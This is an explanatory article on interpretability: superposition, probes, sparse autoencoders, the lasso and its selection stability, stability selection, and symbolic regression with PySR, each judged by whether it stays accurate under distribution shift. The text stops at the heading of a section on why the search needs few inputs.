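# Sparse and Symbolic Explanations of Neural Networks, and Whether They Hold When Inputs Change

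## What is being explained, and what does it mean for an explanation to survive new inputs?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a very large number of simple calculations. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines those calculations by adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit a set of examples. The resulting program works, but the people who trained it cannot read it. Sparse and symbolic explanations replace part of the program with something people can read, such as a short list of the internal quantities that matter or a short formula. Showing that an explanation fits the inputs used to produce it does not establish that it stays accurate on different inputs, which is harder to determine.

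### Layers, neurons and transformers

A neural network calculates in layers, each of which turns a list of numbers into a new list for the next layer. Each neuron in a layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. One such function, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5 that receives the numbers 1 and 0.5 outputs 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. This output is called the neuron's activation. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations change with the input.

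A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and most current ones are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, describe this list (the "residual stream") as a shared channel that every layer takes in and adds to. A layer adds to it twice. Its attention step moves information between tokens, so that the list for "it" can pick up material from the noun that "it" stands for. Its block of neurons, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then processes each token's list separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, with *h* for the lists:

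*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h*), and then *h″* = *h′* + MLP(*h′*).

After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every possible next token. Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can study one layer's contribution separately.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Some neurons stand for a single concept, which makes them easy to interpret. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point to neurons in image networks that respond to curves. In large language models such neurons seem to be rare, and many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Elhage and colleagues explored one possible explanation, superposition, in which a network encodes more concepts than it has activation dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

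Take a layer with two neurons, so that any pair of activations is a point on a flat sheet, and three concepts: dog, music and Tuesday. Three arrows cannot all stand at right angles on a sheet, but they can stand 120 degrees apart:

- dog at (0.87, 0.5)
- music at (−0.87, 0.5)
- Tuesday at (0, −1)

The second neuron's value is 0.5 for a dog and 0.5 for music, so that neuron alone cannot separate them. The dog direction separates them better. We can measure how much "dog" a point contains by multiplying its coordinates by those of the dog arrow and adding the results. A text about a dog alone scores 1 for dog and −0.5 for each of the other concepts, and a ReLU sets the negative scores to zero. A text about a dog and music lands at (0, 1), where dog and music each score only 0.5. When all three concepts are present, the arrows cancel and the point sits at zero, the same place as a text with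 none of them. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. The arrangement is useful only when concepts rarely occur together.

Their experiments with tiny networks support this. They trained the networks to compress five artificial features of varying importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

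This is less settled for large models, where Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), another survey, points out that neurons can respond to several concepts even when the concepts' directions do not overlap, because those directions may not line up with individual neurons. It adds that nobody has measured how much superposition and this misalignment each contribute in a trained model. A single neuron is an unreliable unit of explanation in either case, because it can respond to more than one concept.

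### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to predict some property of the input, which is roughly Belinkov's definition in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). A researcher runs the model on sentences with known labels (say, positive or negative in tone), records the activations at one layer, and fits a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the method and reported that the classes became easier to separate this way with every deeper layer. A dense probe may put weight on every activation, while a sparse probe uses only a few. If either kind succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but Barez and colleagues stress that the network may never use it. The usual check is to erase the probe's direction from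 the activations and see whether the output changes.

Probes are often scored by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, while a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank negative cases above positive ones. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off between "yes" and "no", so if all of a probe's scores fall by the same amount on new data, its AUROC doesn't change, even if the old cut-off now misclassifies many cases.

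A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network trained without labels to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. In the dog, music and Tuesday example, a good dictionary would hold the three arrows, and the SAE would describe a point by how much of each arrow it contains. Real dictionaries are far bigger. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) used SAEs with about 131,000 entries on Gemma 2, a Google language model. Barez and colleagues report that one popular design commonly lets through 32 to 150 entries per token. Each unit of the SAE's code is called a latent. Latents have no names at first, so people or other language models look at the texts that activate a latent most strongly and guess what it stands for.

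Authors use "feature" for many things. Here it means any measurable internal quantity that could be an input to a regression, such as a neuron's activation, a direction in activation space, or an SAE latent.

### A short list and a short formula

Sparse explanation methods start with thousands of candidate features and keep a handful, called the selected set. They usually do this with an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero. Symbolic regression instead searches for a short mathematical expression, called a surrogate, that imitates the network or one part of it. The two methods can be combined by using the penalty to choose the features and the search to find a formula over them.

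People want such explanations for different reasons. One is inspection. A bank may want to know whether its loan model, which never receives an applicant's sex, has inferred it from other details, and a few features that encode sex would give an auditor somewhere to look. Another is scientific discovery. A physicist who trains a network on the recorded motions of planets may want to extract a force law from it, either to compare with the known law or to propose one where none is known. A third is monitoring. Heindrich and colleagues describe 2024 work by Trenton Bricken and others that compared SAE features with ordinary probes for detecting text about bioweapons. The SAE-based detectors were competitive but more brittle, and a mismatch in text format between training stages could hurt their performance.

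The general worry is that an explanation will be brittle in this way on inputs outside the data it was fitted to, such as the bank's next applicants, a planetary system with heavier planets, or requests phrased in an unexpected way.

### How the inputs can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data an explanation was fitted on and the data it is used on. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule linking input to label stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of posts from two social media platforms. People write about different things on each platform, but a given post expresses the same sentiment on either.

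Sometimes the rule linking inputs to labels changes. The same work notes that "local news" covers different articles for newspapers in different places. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives a medical example, in which a hazy pattern on a chest X-ray that counted as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 might count as COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

Compositional shift combines familiar concepts in ways that never occurred in training. For example, a model trained on yellow apples and green bananas is given a green apple. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) uses photographs of birds. Training covers waterbirds on water, landbirds on land and landbirds on water, and the test adds waterbirds on land. Under the paper's definition, every attribute has appeared in training, and the way attributes produce an image has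 not changed. Superposition makes this shift harder to handle, because the directions representing concepts that rarely occurred together in training now interfere with each other.

These categories depend on what counts as the input. A duck photographed on grass is still a duck, so the rule from whole photograph to species hasn't changed. But if an explanation kept only a "water in the background" feature, the rule from that feature to species has changed, because water no longer goes with waterbirds as it did. Water was a spurious feature, one that predicted the label only through a correlation that could disappear. Sparse explanations are more vulnerable to this than the full network because they leave out other features that might have helped.

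It is even harder to say whether the rule stayed the same when the new inputs fall outside the range of the old ones. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that a standard measure of change in the rule has no definite value in this case. If all the fitting data have *x* between 0 and 10, they are consistent with any right answer at *x* = 20, and so with any amount of change there. Judging whether a formula fitted to these data holds at 20 therefore requires an outside assumption, such as a physical law that holds everywhere.

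### Three claims that people run together

Someone who reports that an explanation "generalises" may mean any of the following.

- Predictive accuracy: the explanation, left as it was, still predicts the correct label on the new data.
- Fidelity: the explanation still matches what the network does on the new data, mistakes included.
- Stable selection: refitting on the new data picks the same features, or, for a formula, the same expression.

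Testing predictive accuracy requires new inputs with correct labels, while testing fidelity requires only the network's behaviour on new inputs. Testing stable selection requires fitting the explanation again. It also requires a baseline for how much the selection changes between samples from the same source, because correlated features can replace each other even then. With SAEs, the candidate features can also change. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features.

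An invented example shows how the three differ. A network sorts photographs of mushrooms into poisonous and edible. One neuron, R, switches on for red caps, and another, S, for white spots. The network outputs "poisonous" exactly when S is on, but its users don't know this. In the home forest, 50 mushrooms are red and poisonous, and 50 are brown, unspotted and edible. All the red ones have white spots except one, whose spots were washed off by rain. A researcher fits a one-feature explanation to the true labels. R matches all 100 labels and S matches 99, so the researcher chooses "poisonous if R is on".

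We can take it to three other forests of 100 mushrooms each. In the wet forest, rain has washed the spots off 40 of the 50 red, poisonous mushrooms. In the lookalike forest, the mushrooms look the same as they do at home, but the red ones are harmless and the brown ones are poisonous. In the sunny forest, all 50 poisonous mushrooms have spots, but the caps of two have faded to brown.

| Forest | Explanation agrees with true label | Explanation agrees with network | Feature chosen on refitting |
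|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 100 | 99 | R |
| Wet | 100 | 60 | R |
| Lookalike | 0 | 99 | R, with its weight reversed |
| Sunny | 98 | 98 | S |

In the wet forest, the explanation still classifies every mushroom correctly, but it predicts the network's outputs poorly because the network now passes 40 poisonous mushrooms as edible. An auditor who checked the explanation only against the labels would miss this danger. In the lookalike forest, the explanation describes the network almost perfectly, but using it to choose what to eat would be fatal. Refitting there still selects R, but the weight on R has changed sign, so a stable selected set can be little evidence that an explanation has held. In the sunny forest, the old explanation loses hardly any accuracy, but a researcher who started there would have published a different explanation, which happens to be the one that describes the network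 correctly.

Real experiments also separate these claims, though less neatly. Heindrich and colleagues looked for latents in Gemma 2 that show whether a question is answerable. On the dataset of passages and questions they used for the search, a dense probe reached an accuracy of about 0.9 and the best single latents about 0.8. The probe and these latents both did well on some other kinds of question and badly on others. At one layer, the dictionary contained latents that worked for yes/no questions, equations and questions about celebrities, but the original search had not picked them. Predictive accuracy therefore varied across kinds of question, and selection was unstable even though usable features existed. The experiment did not settle fidelity, because the labels recorded whether a question was answerable, not what Gemma 2 would have replied.

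## How does an L1 penalty pick out a few features?

A probe on a language model can have hundreds of thousands of candidate features and only a few thousand labelled examples. Ordinary least squares, which minimises only the squared error, gives nearly every feature some weight, and when features outnumber examples, many different sets of weights fit the examples perfectly. An L1 penalty adds a term proportional to the total absolute size of the weights, so a feature ends up in the explanation only if it reduces the error by more than its weight adds to the penalty.

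### The lasso and its logistic version

Statisticians call least squares with an L1 penalty the lasso. Write *y*ᵢ for the label of example *i*, *x*ᵢⱼ for the value of feature *j* on that example, and *w*ⱼ for the feature's weight. The lasso finds the weights that minimise

½ Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |*w*ⱼ|.

The first term is half the squared error and the second is the penalty. The researcher sets λ, and making a weight larger in size lowers the total only if it reduces the first term by more than λ per unit of added weight. With λ at zero this is ordinary least squares, and with λ large enough every weight is zero. Some authors leave out the half, so they need twice the λ to get the same fit.

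Many probes predict a yes or a no instead of a quantity. The logistic version turns the weighted sum into a probability, *p*ᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ)), and minimises

−Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ)] + λ Σⱼ |*w*ⱼ|,

where *y*ᵢ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The first term is large when the probe gives a low probability to what actually happened. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, used this objective to look for neurons that predict when a language model will hallucinate, meaning that it gives a plausible but false answer. They report the strength of the penalty as *C* = 1/λ, so a small *C* means a strong penalty and a short list.

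### Why some weights become exactly zero

The easiest case to work through has features that are uncorrelated with one another, each scaled so that its squared values add up to 1. If we multiply out the squared error, all the terms that mix two features vanish, and the total cost splits into a separate cost for each feature. Apart from a constant, that cost is

½(*w* − *b*)² + λ|*w*|,

where *b* is the weight that ordinary least squares would give the feature.

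For positive *w*, the slope of this cost is *w* − *b* + λ. It reaches zero at *w* = *b* − λ, which is positive only if *b* is larger than λ. For negative *w*, the slope reaches zero at *w* = *b* + λ, which is negative only if *b* is below −λ. If *b* lies between −λ and λ, the cost rises in both directions from zero, so zero is the best weight. The lasso therefore moves each least-squares weight towards zero by λ, stopping at zero if it would otherwise cross it. This is called soft-thresholding.

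Suppose the least-squares weights are 3.0, 0.8 and −0.4, and λ is 1. The lasso weights are then 2.0, 0 and 0. We can check the second weight by hand. Leaving it at zero adds ½ × 0.8² = 0.32 to the lasso objective, while raising it to 0.1 adds ½ × 0.7² + 0.1 = 0.345, which is worse.

A squared penalty, usually called L2 or ridge, shrinks all three weights but sets none of them to zero. With ½λ*w*² in place of λ|*w*|, the best weight is *b*/(1 + λ), and the same three features get 1.5, 0.4 and −0.2. The weights stay nonzero because the squared penalty is very small for small weights. With λ at 1, cutting a weight from 0.01 to zero reduces the L1 penalty by 0.01 but the squared penalty by only 0.00005, so under the squared penalty even a tiny improvement in fit can keep the weight from reaching zero.

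The L1 penalty also shrinks the weights it keeps. It reduced the first feature's weight from 3.0 to 2.0. A common fix is to use the lasso only to choose the features and then refit their weights without the penalty.

When features are correlated, there is no such simple formula, but a similar test applies. *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* (Zhao and Yu, 2006) states it as a lemma. The test uses the sum, over all examples, of a feature's value times the error that remains after fitting. In the notation used here, this sum is exactly λ in size for every selected feature and at most λ for every other one. Whether a feature is selected therefore depends on what it adds to the other selected features, so one that predicts the label very well on its own can still get a weight of zero.

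### Choosing λ and the scale of the features

Researchers usually choose λ by validation. In ten-fold cross-validation, they split the data into ten parts, fit on nine, measure the error on the tenth, repeat this for each part, and take the λ with the lowest average error. This works well for prediction, but it tends to keep too many features.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) show in *Stability Selection* that the lasso can select irrelevant features when λ is chosen by cross-validation. They used data on a bacterium that makes vitamin B2, with the activity of 4,088 genes in each of 115 samples. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, which destroyed any real link between the shuffled genes and vitamin production. The lasso still selected 14 of the shuffled genes. A few useless features with small weights do little harm to predictions, whereas a λ high enough to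 remove them would also shrink the useful weights. An auditor, or anyone else who wants to identify the features that matter, probably needs a stronger penalty than the one that predicts best.

Gao and colleagues added a second criterion. They tried a range of penalty strengths and kept the one with the highest sum of two scores: the probe's accuracy on held-out examples, and the language model's performance on trivia questions after they suppressed the selected neurons. The second score falls if the selected neurons include some that the model needs for other tasks. But neither criterion tests for distribution shift if the held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples.

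The scale of the features also affects which ones the lasso picks. If we record a neuron's activation in units ten times smaller, its values become ten times larger, so the weight it needs and the penalty on that weight become ten times smaller. The lasso would therefore favour features whose values happen to be large. To prevent this, we usually divide each feature by its standard deviation on the fitting data.

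This scaling gives rarely active features very large values when they are active. For example, if a neuron outputs 1 on one input in 10,000 and 0 on the rest, its standard deviation is about 0.01. After scaling, its value when active is about 100, so a weight of 0.05 adds 5 to the prediction. That hardly matters on the fitting data, but the neuron could dominate the explanation on new data where it is active on one input in ten.

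### Fixing the number of features directly

The lasso controls the number of selected features only indirectly, through λ. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, limit that number directly. Their *k*-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most *k* non-zero weights, so setting *k* = 1 identifies the single neuron that best predicts a property of the text. They trained such probes for more than 100 properties on seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

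A layer with 10,000 neurons contains about 167 billion sets of three, and no known method finds the best set quickly in every case. Gurnee and colleagues compared several shortcuts. The simplest ranks neurons one at a time, for example by how far a neuron's average activation differs between positive and negative examples, and keeps the top *k*. Another ranks them by the size of their weights in an L1-penalised probe. The paper adds adaptive thresholding, which fits a probe, keeps the neurons with the largest weights, refits on those, and repeats with fewer neurons each time. For small *k*, it also uses an exact algorithm that can prove its set is the best. To save time, adaptive thresholding and the exact algorithm both start from a shortlist of neurons with large average differences, so the proof covers only sets drawn from that shortlist. After every kind of selection, the researchers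 refit the weights on the *k* chosen neurons, which removes the lasso's shrinkage.

Ranking neurons one at a time ignores overlap between them. If two neurons carry the same information, both rank highly, and a list of two may include both and omit a complementary neuron. The lasso and the exact search avoid this because they evaluate features jointly.

An L1 penalty can produce a short list only if a few of the candidate features are enough to represent the property. In the earlier example with dog, music and Tuesday, the dog direction was (0.87, 0.5). A latent for that direction needs one weight of 1, whereas building it from the two neurons takes two weights with a total of 1.37. Gurnee and colleagues probed the neurons inside the MLP blocks because the nonlinear function there acts on each neuron separately, which makes single neurons more likely to be meaningful. They saw no reason to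 expect sparsity in the residual stream. In the middle layers, some broad properties, such as whether a text is Python code, seemed to have dedicated MLP neurons. In early layers, compound words such as "social security" were spread over several neurons, each of which also responded to many unrelated phrases.

The choice of negative examples can determine which neuron a probe selects. The paper gives the example of a probe for politicians. If the dataset contains only names of politicians and other people, a neuron that responds to anything political does as well as a neuron for politicians. If the negative examples are random words, a neuron for people in general does nearly as well, because few random words refer to people. A probe using either of these broader neurons could score highly on held-out data from the same dataset, then fail on text about elections (for the political neuron)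 or footballers (for the people neuron).

### What happens when two features carry the same information

The politician case is one instance of a general problem with correlated features. For an extreme version, suppose two features have identical values throughout the fitting data, and the label is always twice that value. Weights of 2 and 0 fit perfectly, as do 1 and 1, or 0 and 2. In the new data, one feature drops to 0 while the other stays at 1.

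| Weights | L1 cost | Squared cost | Prediction, both at 1 | Prediction, second at 0 | Prediction, first at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The three explanations have the same error and the same L1 penalty, so the lasso's objective doesn't favor any of them. (The penalty would shrink all three by the same proportion, so the comparison still holds.) Which one a researcher gets depends on details of the software, such as the order in which it processes the features. But the explanations make different predictions when the second feature drops to zero: 2, 1 and 0.

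If the label really follows the first feature, 2 is the right answer and the second feature was spurious. But the fitting data don't show which feature the label follows, and more of the same data wouldn't help. All three explanations would score perfectly on an in-distribution test. The choice between them is therefore arbitrary at the time of fitting, even though it determines how well the explanation holds after the shift.

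Features in real networks are seldom exact copies of each other. When two features are nearly identical, the lasso usually has a single best solution, but which feature it selects can depend on the few examples where they differ, and another sample might lead it to select the other. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) report signs of this among neurons in a Google language model.

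### When does the lasso find the right features?

Arbitrary choice between copies is not the only way to go wrong. The lasso can also select a wrong feature consistently, however much data it has. Zhao and Yu built a small example with 1,000 data points. Two independent features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, determine the label, apart from noise. A third has no influence on the label but is a blend of the other two:

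*x*₃ = ⅔*x*₁ + ⅔*x*₂ + ⅓*e*,

where *e* is unrelated noise. When the true weights on *x*₁ and *x*₂ were 2 and 3, the lasso selected *x*₃ first and never dropped it, whatever the value of λ.

One unit of weight on *x*₃ can replace two-thirds of a unit on *x*₁ and two-thirds on *x*₂, which reduces the penalty from 1⅓ to 1. Using *x*₃ also brings in some of the noise *e*, but when the weight on *x*₃ is small enough, the squared error this adds is smaller than the reduction in the penalty. Giving *x*₃ at least a little weight therefore always lowers the sum of squared error and penalty.

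When Zhao and Yu changed the first true weight from 2 to −2, the lasso set *x*₃ to zero at a suitable λ. Because *x*₃ now pushes in the wrong direction for *x*₁, any weight it saves on *x*₂ has to be added back on *x*₁.

The general rule is the irrepresentable condition. Take a feature that doesn't belong in the true set and find the weights that best reproduce it from the features that do. Give each of these weights a plus sign if the corresponding feature's true effect on the label is positive and a minus sign if it is negative, and add them up. The condition requires the total to stay below 1 in absolute value for every feature outside the true set. In the example, the total is ⅔ + ⅔ = 1⅓ in the first case and −⅔ + ⅔ = 0 in the second. In symbols, with *C*₁₁ for the correlations among the true features, *C*₂₁ for those between the other features and the true ones, and *s* for the list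 of signs:

|*C*₂₁ *C*₁₁⁻¹ *s*| < 1, for every feature outside the true set.

Zhao and Yu proved that the lasso's chance of selecting exactly the true features, with the right signs, approaches 1 as the sample grows, if the totals stay below 1 by some fixed margin and λ grows with the sample at a suitable rate. They also proved that, for a fixed number of features, no choice of λ achieves this if the condition on the totals fails. In one simulation with 32 features, five of them relevant, they tried 100 random patterns of correlation. Some value of λ gave the right set almost every time when the total was below 0.8, but hardly ever when it was above 1.3.

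The condition certainly holds if all correlations are smaller than 1/(2*q* − 1), where *q* is the number of relevant features, but for ten relevant features that means correlations below about 0.05. Zhao and Yu also drew 1,000 random correlation patterns for each of several numbers of features. With an eighth of the features relevant, the condition held for every pattern with 8 features but for only 19.5% of those with 256. With a quarter relevant, it held for 72.7% of patterns with 8 features and none with 256. Meinshausen and Yu (2008) also say in *Lasso-Type Recovery of Sparse Representations for High-Dimensional Data* that the condition can easily fail.

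These percentages don't carry over directly to neural networks. In this simulation, the number of relevant features grew with the total, whereas a concept might depend on only two neurons out of 10,000. With just one relevant feature, the condition always holds unless another feature is perfectly correlated with it. The correlations between a trained network's neurons also aren't random. A bigger practical problem is that nobody can check the condition on a real network without already knowing the true set. If a concept is spread over many neurons in superposition, there may be no small true set to find.

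The lasso can still predict well when the condition fails. Meinshausen and Bühlmann note that its weights can still approach the true weights as the data grow, so the wrong features stay in the list but with small weights. Zhao and Yu therefore mention a two-stage approach, in which the lasso first selects some features and an exhaustive search then looks for the best subset of them. This requires a second fit, and the first selection must be small enough to search.

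### Why a sparse method can't also be stable

A theorem in *Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) limits how far a better sparse method could keep the short list without the arbitrariness. The theorem concerns the stability of prediction error, not directly which features are selected. A method is stable if removing one training example and retraining changes its error on a test point by no more than some limit. This limit must hold for every training set, removed example and test point, and must shrink as the number of examples grows. Regression with a squared penalty is stable, with a limit that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of examples. Xu and colleagues proved that the limit for the lasso doesn't shrink at all.

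Their proof uses duplicated features, like the two above. If we add one training example in which the first feature is 0, the second is 1, and the label is 0, weights of (2, 0) fit it too, so the lasso can return them. If we then remove that example, the two features are identical in all the remaining data, and (0, 2) is as good a solution as (2, 0). If the lasso returns (0, 2), its prediction for the removed example is 2 instead of 0. Adding a million more examples with identical features wouldn't change this. In general, the change can be as large as the lasso's worst possible error on any data with half as many features.

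Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012), in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, extended the result from the lasso to sparse algorithms in general, showing that a sparse algorithm cannot be stable in this sense.

This worst-case result relies on exact copies and an unlucky choice between equal solutions, so it doesn't show that the lasso usually predicts badly. The 2008 paper proves that the lasso's predictions approach the best linear ones as data from the same source accumulate, by treating the lasso as a regression protected against noise in the features. But the worst case is a concern for explanations under shift, because the example that causes the trouble is the only one in which the two copies differ, and a distribution shift can make them differ in many inputs at once.

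### The elastic net and stability selection

The elastic net gives up some sparsity. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, combine the two penalties, which in the notation used here means minimising

½ × squared error + λ₁ Σⱼ |*w*ⱼ| + ½λ₂ Σⱼ *w*ⱼ².

The L1 part still sets weak features to zero, and the squared part chooses among solutions with the same L1 penalty. In the table above, all three solutions have an L1 penalty of 2, but (1, 1) has the lowest squared penalty, so the elastic net splits the weight equally. Zou and Hastie call this the grouping effect, in which strongly correlated features tend to enter or leave the model together. In a talk of the same title, Zou says the lasso may do poorly when features greatly outnumber examples and when features are highly correlated. Both conditions can easily arise for a sparse probe on a language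 model.

Splitting the weight between the two copies can reduce the average error if they later differ. Suppose the label follows the first feature and the second drops to zero. The elastic net predicts 1 where the answer is 2, a squared error of 1. A lasso that picked one copy at random has a squared error of either 0 or 4, which averages 2. However, the elastic net is certain to be wrong here, and a researcher who knew the right feature would do better using it alone. The elastic net also adds a second penalty to tune and can produce a longer list of features. If ten neurons carry nearly the same signal, all ten may appear. The longer list may still be less misleading to an auditor, because it shows that the data could not separate the ten.

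Stability selection keeps the lasso but runs it many times. Meinshausen and Bühlmann draw a random half of the examples, fit the lasso, record which features it selects, and repeat this about 100 times. They keep the features whose selection rate passes a threshold, typically between 60% and 90%. The method comes with a limit on mistakes. If the lasso selects *q* features on average from *p* candidates and the threshold is π, the expected number of wrong features in the final list is at most

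*q*² / ((2π − 1)*p*).

With 10,000 candidate features and 50 selected on average, that is about 0.3 wrong features at a threshold of 90% and 1.25 at a threshold of 60%.

The proof assumes that the lasso does no worse than random guessing and that all irrelevant features are equally likely to be selected by mistake. The second assumption is doubtful for neurons, since an irrelevant neuron that correlates with a relevant one is much more likely to be selected than other irrelevant neurons. According to *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022), Shah and Samworth later proved limits that need neither assumption. Their version, described in *Variable selection with error control* (2011), draws the halves in complementary pairs. It limits how many features with a low chance of selection end up on the list, whether or not they are truly irrelevant. It also allows a lower threshold, and so a longer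 list, for the same control over errors.

On the vitamin data, the first four features that stability selection picked were all among the six unshuffled genes. A variant called the randomised lasso picked all six before any shuffled gene. It multiplies each feature's penalty by a random factor in every run, so a feature like *x*₃ above, which gets in because it incurs a slightly smaller penalty than the true ones, loses its advantage in some runs. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that the randomised lasso can find the true set even where the irrepresentable condition fails, under a weaker condition on the correlations and provided that no true weight is too small.

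Meinshausen and Bühlmann estimate that 100 runs of the method take about three times as long as ten-fold cross-validation when features outnumber examples, and about 5.5 times as long if the work grows in proportion to the number of examples. Each run also uses only half the examples, so features with weak effects can drop out of the list.

If two neurons are near-copies and the lasso selects one in half of the runs and the other in the rest, neither passes a 60% threshold, and the final list may omit the strongest signal in the data. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest counting how often the lasso selects at least one member of a group, but the researcher then has to decide on the groups.

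All the half-samples also come from the same data, so a feature can pass the threshold because of a correlation that holds only in that data. In the home forest, red caps matched one more label than white spots did, because of the mushroom that had lost its spots. A random half of the data has a 50% chance of including that mushroom. If it does, red caps match more labels, and otherwise the two features tie. If a coin toss settles the ties, a search for the best single feature selects red caps in 75% of the runs. With a threshold of 70%, the researcher would report red caps as a stable choice, although the network responds only to the spots.

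## How does symbolic regression turn part of a network into a formula?

The lasso can only build weighted sums of the features it receives. If a neuron's output depends on the product of two features, a weighted sum of them will usually fit badly. Symbolic regression searches over the shape of the formula as well as its constants, so it can return the product itself.

A researcher runs the network on sample data, records the inputs and outputs of one part, and searches for a formula that predicts those outputs from those inputs. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, call this symbolic distillation. Their software records the data, fits a separate formula to each output, and can then run the network with the formulas in place of the original part. Because the formulas are fitted to the part's own outputs, the search optimizes for fidelity to the network.

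### Formulas as trees

Search programs usually store a formula as an expression tree, with operations at the branching points and variables or constants at the ends. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Regression Gradients*, draws the tree for

1.4(*x*₁ + 9) / (2 + sin *x*₂).

The tree has division at the top. The left branch multiplies 1.4 by the sum of *x*₁ and 9, and the right branch adds 2 to the sine of *x*₂. The ten nodes are five operations (one division, one multiplication, two additions and a sine) and five constants or variables (1.4, *x*₁, 9, 2 and *x*₂).

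*Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, an open-source search program that uses this count as its default measure of complexity. Users can change the measure, because two formulas of the same length may not seem equally simple to them. Cranmer's example is the dilogarithm, a special function familiar in particle physics that would look very strange to someone who studies fluids.

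### The search in PySR

PySR uses an evolutionary search, which improves a pool of formulas by random changes and selection. With the default settings in Cranmer's paper, it starts with 40 separate populations of 1,000 random formulas, each with three nodes. It then repeats the following steps.

1. PySR holds a tournament by drawing 12 formulas at random from one population and ranking them, mainly by their error. The best one wins with probability 0.9. Otherwise PySR removes it and gives the next best the same chance.
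2. It copies the winner and mutates the copy, for instance by changing a sine to a cosine, rescaling a constant, inserting a node, or replacing a whole branch with one variable.
3. About 1% of the time, it performs a crossover instead, in which two tournament winners exchange branches.
4. The new formula replaces the oldest one in the population.
5. After 300,000 rounds of this, PySR simplifies the formulas algebraically.
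6. A standard optimiser adjusts the constants in each formula to reduce its error.
7. Some of the best formulas migrate to other populations, and the cycle starts again.

Unless its constants are fitted, a formula with the right form can score worse than one with the wrong form. If the true law is 3.7*x*₁*x*₂, the candidate 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ has a large error until the optimiser corrects the 0.2. Replacing the oldest formula rather than the worst makes it harder for one early success to take over the population.

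PySR simplifies only occasionally because the search can reach some good formulas only through redundant ones. Cranmer gives the example of *x*·*x* − *x*·*x*, which equals zero. Changing one *x* to *y* produces *x*·*x* − *x*·*y*, but the search could not make this change if it had already simplified the expression to zero.

The search also accepts some mutations that make a formula worse. Apart from an adjustment for complexity, the chance of accepting a mutation that raises the loss (the measure of error) by Δ is exp(−Δ/(0.1*T*)), where *T* falls from 1 to 0 during each round of evolution. If Δ is 0.1, the chance is 37% at the start and about 0.005% when *T* has fallen to 0.1. Accepting worse formulas early on helps the search leave a poor type of formula, and rejecting nearly all of them later helps it refine what it has found.

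PySR penalises formulas whose complexity has recently been common in the population, which keeps both short and long formulas in the pool. A simple alternative that favours short formulas would be to add a fixed penalty per node to the loss, much as the lasso adds λ per unit of weight. PySR isn't guaranteed to find the best formula, and because its search is random, two runs on the same data can produce different formulas.

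### Choosing between accuracy and length

PySR returns the most accurate formula it found at each complexity. The Pareto front consists of the formulas that are more accurate than every simpler one. Because error always falls as formulas on the front become more complex, the researcher needs a rule for choosing one.

PySR scores each formula by how much the logarithm of the loss falls per added node, compared with the next simpler formula on the front:

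score = ln(previous loss / loss) / (added nodes).

Suppose the front contains three formulas.

| Nodes | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | – |
| 6 | 0.01 | ln(10)/2 ≈ 1.15 |
| 11 | 0.009 | ln(1.11)/5 ≈ 0.02 |

The two nodes added in the second row cut the loss by 90%, while the five added in the third cut it by only 10%, so the rule selects the six-node formula. According to PySR's *Features and Options*, the default choice combines accuracy and complexity. In practice, it selects the formula with the highest score among those whose loss is close to the lowest, which excludes formulas that improve steeply early on but are still inaccurate.

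### Why the search needs few inputs

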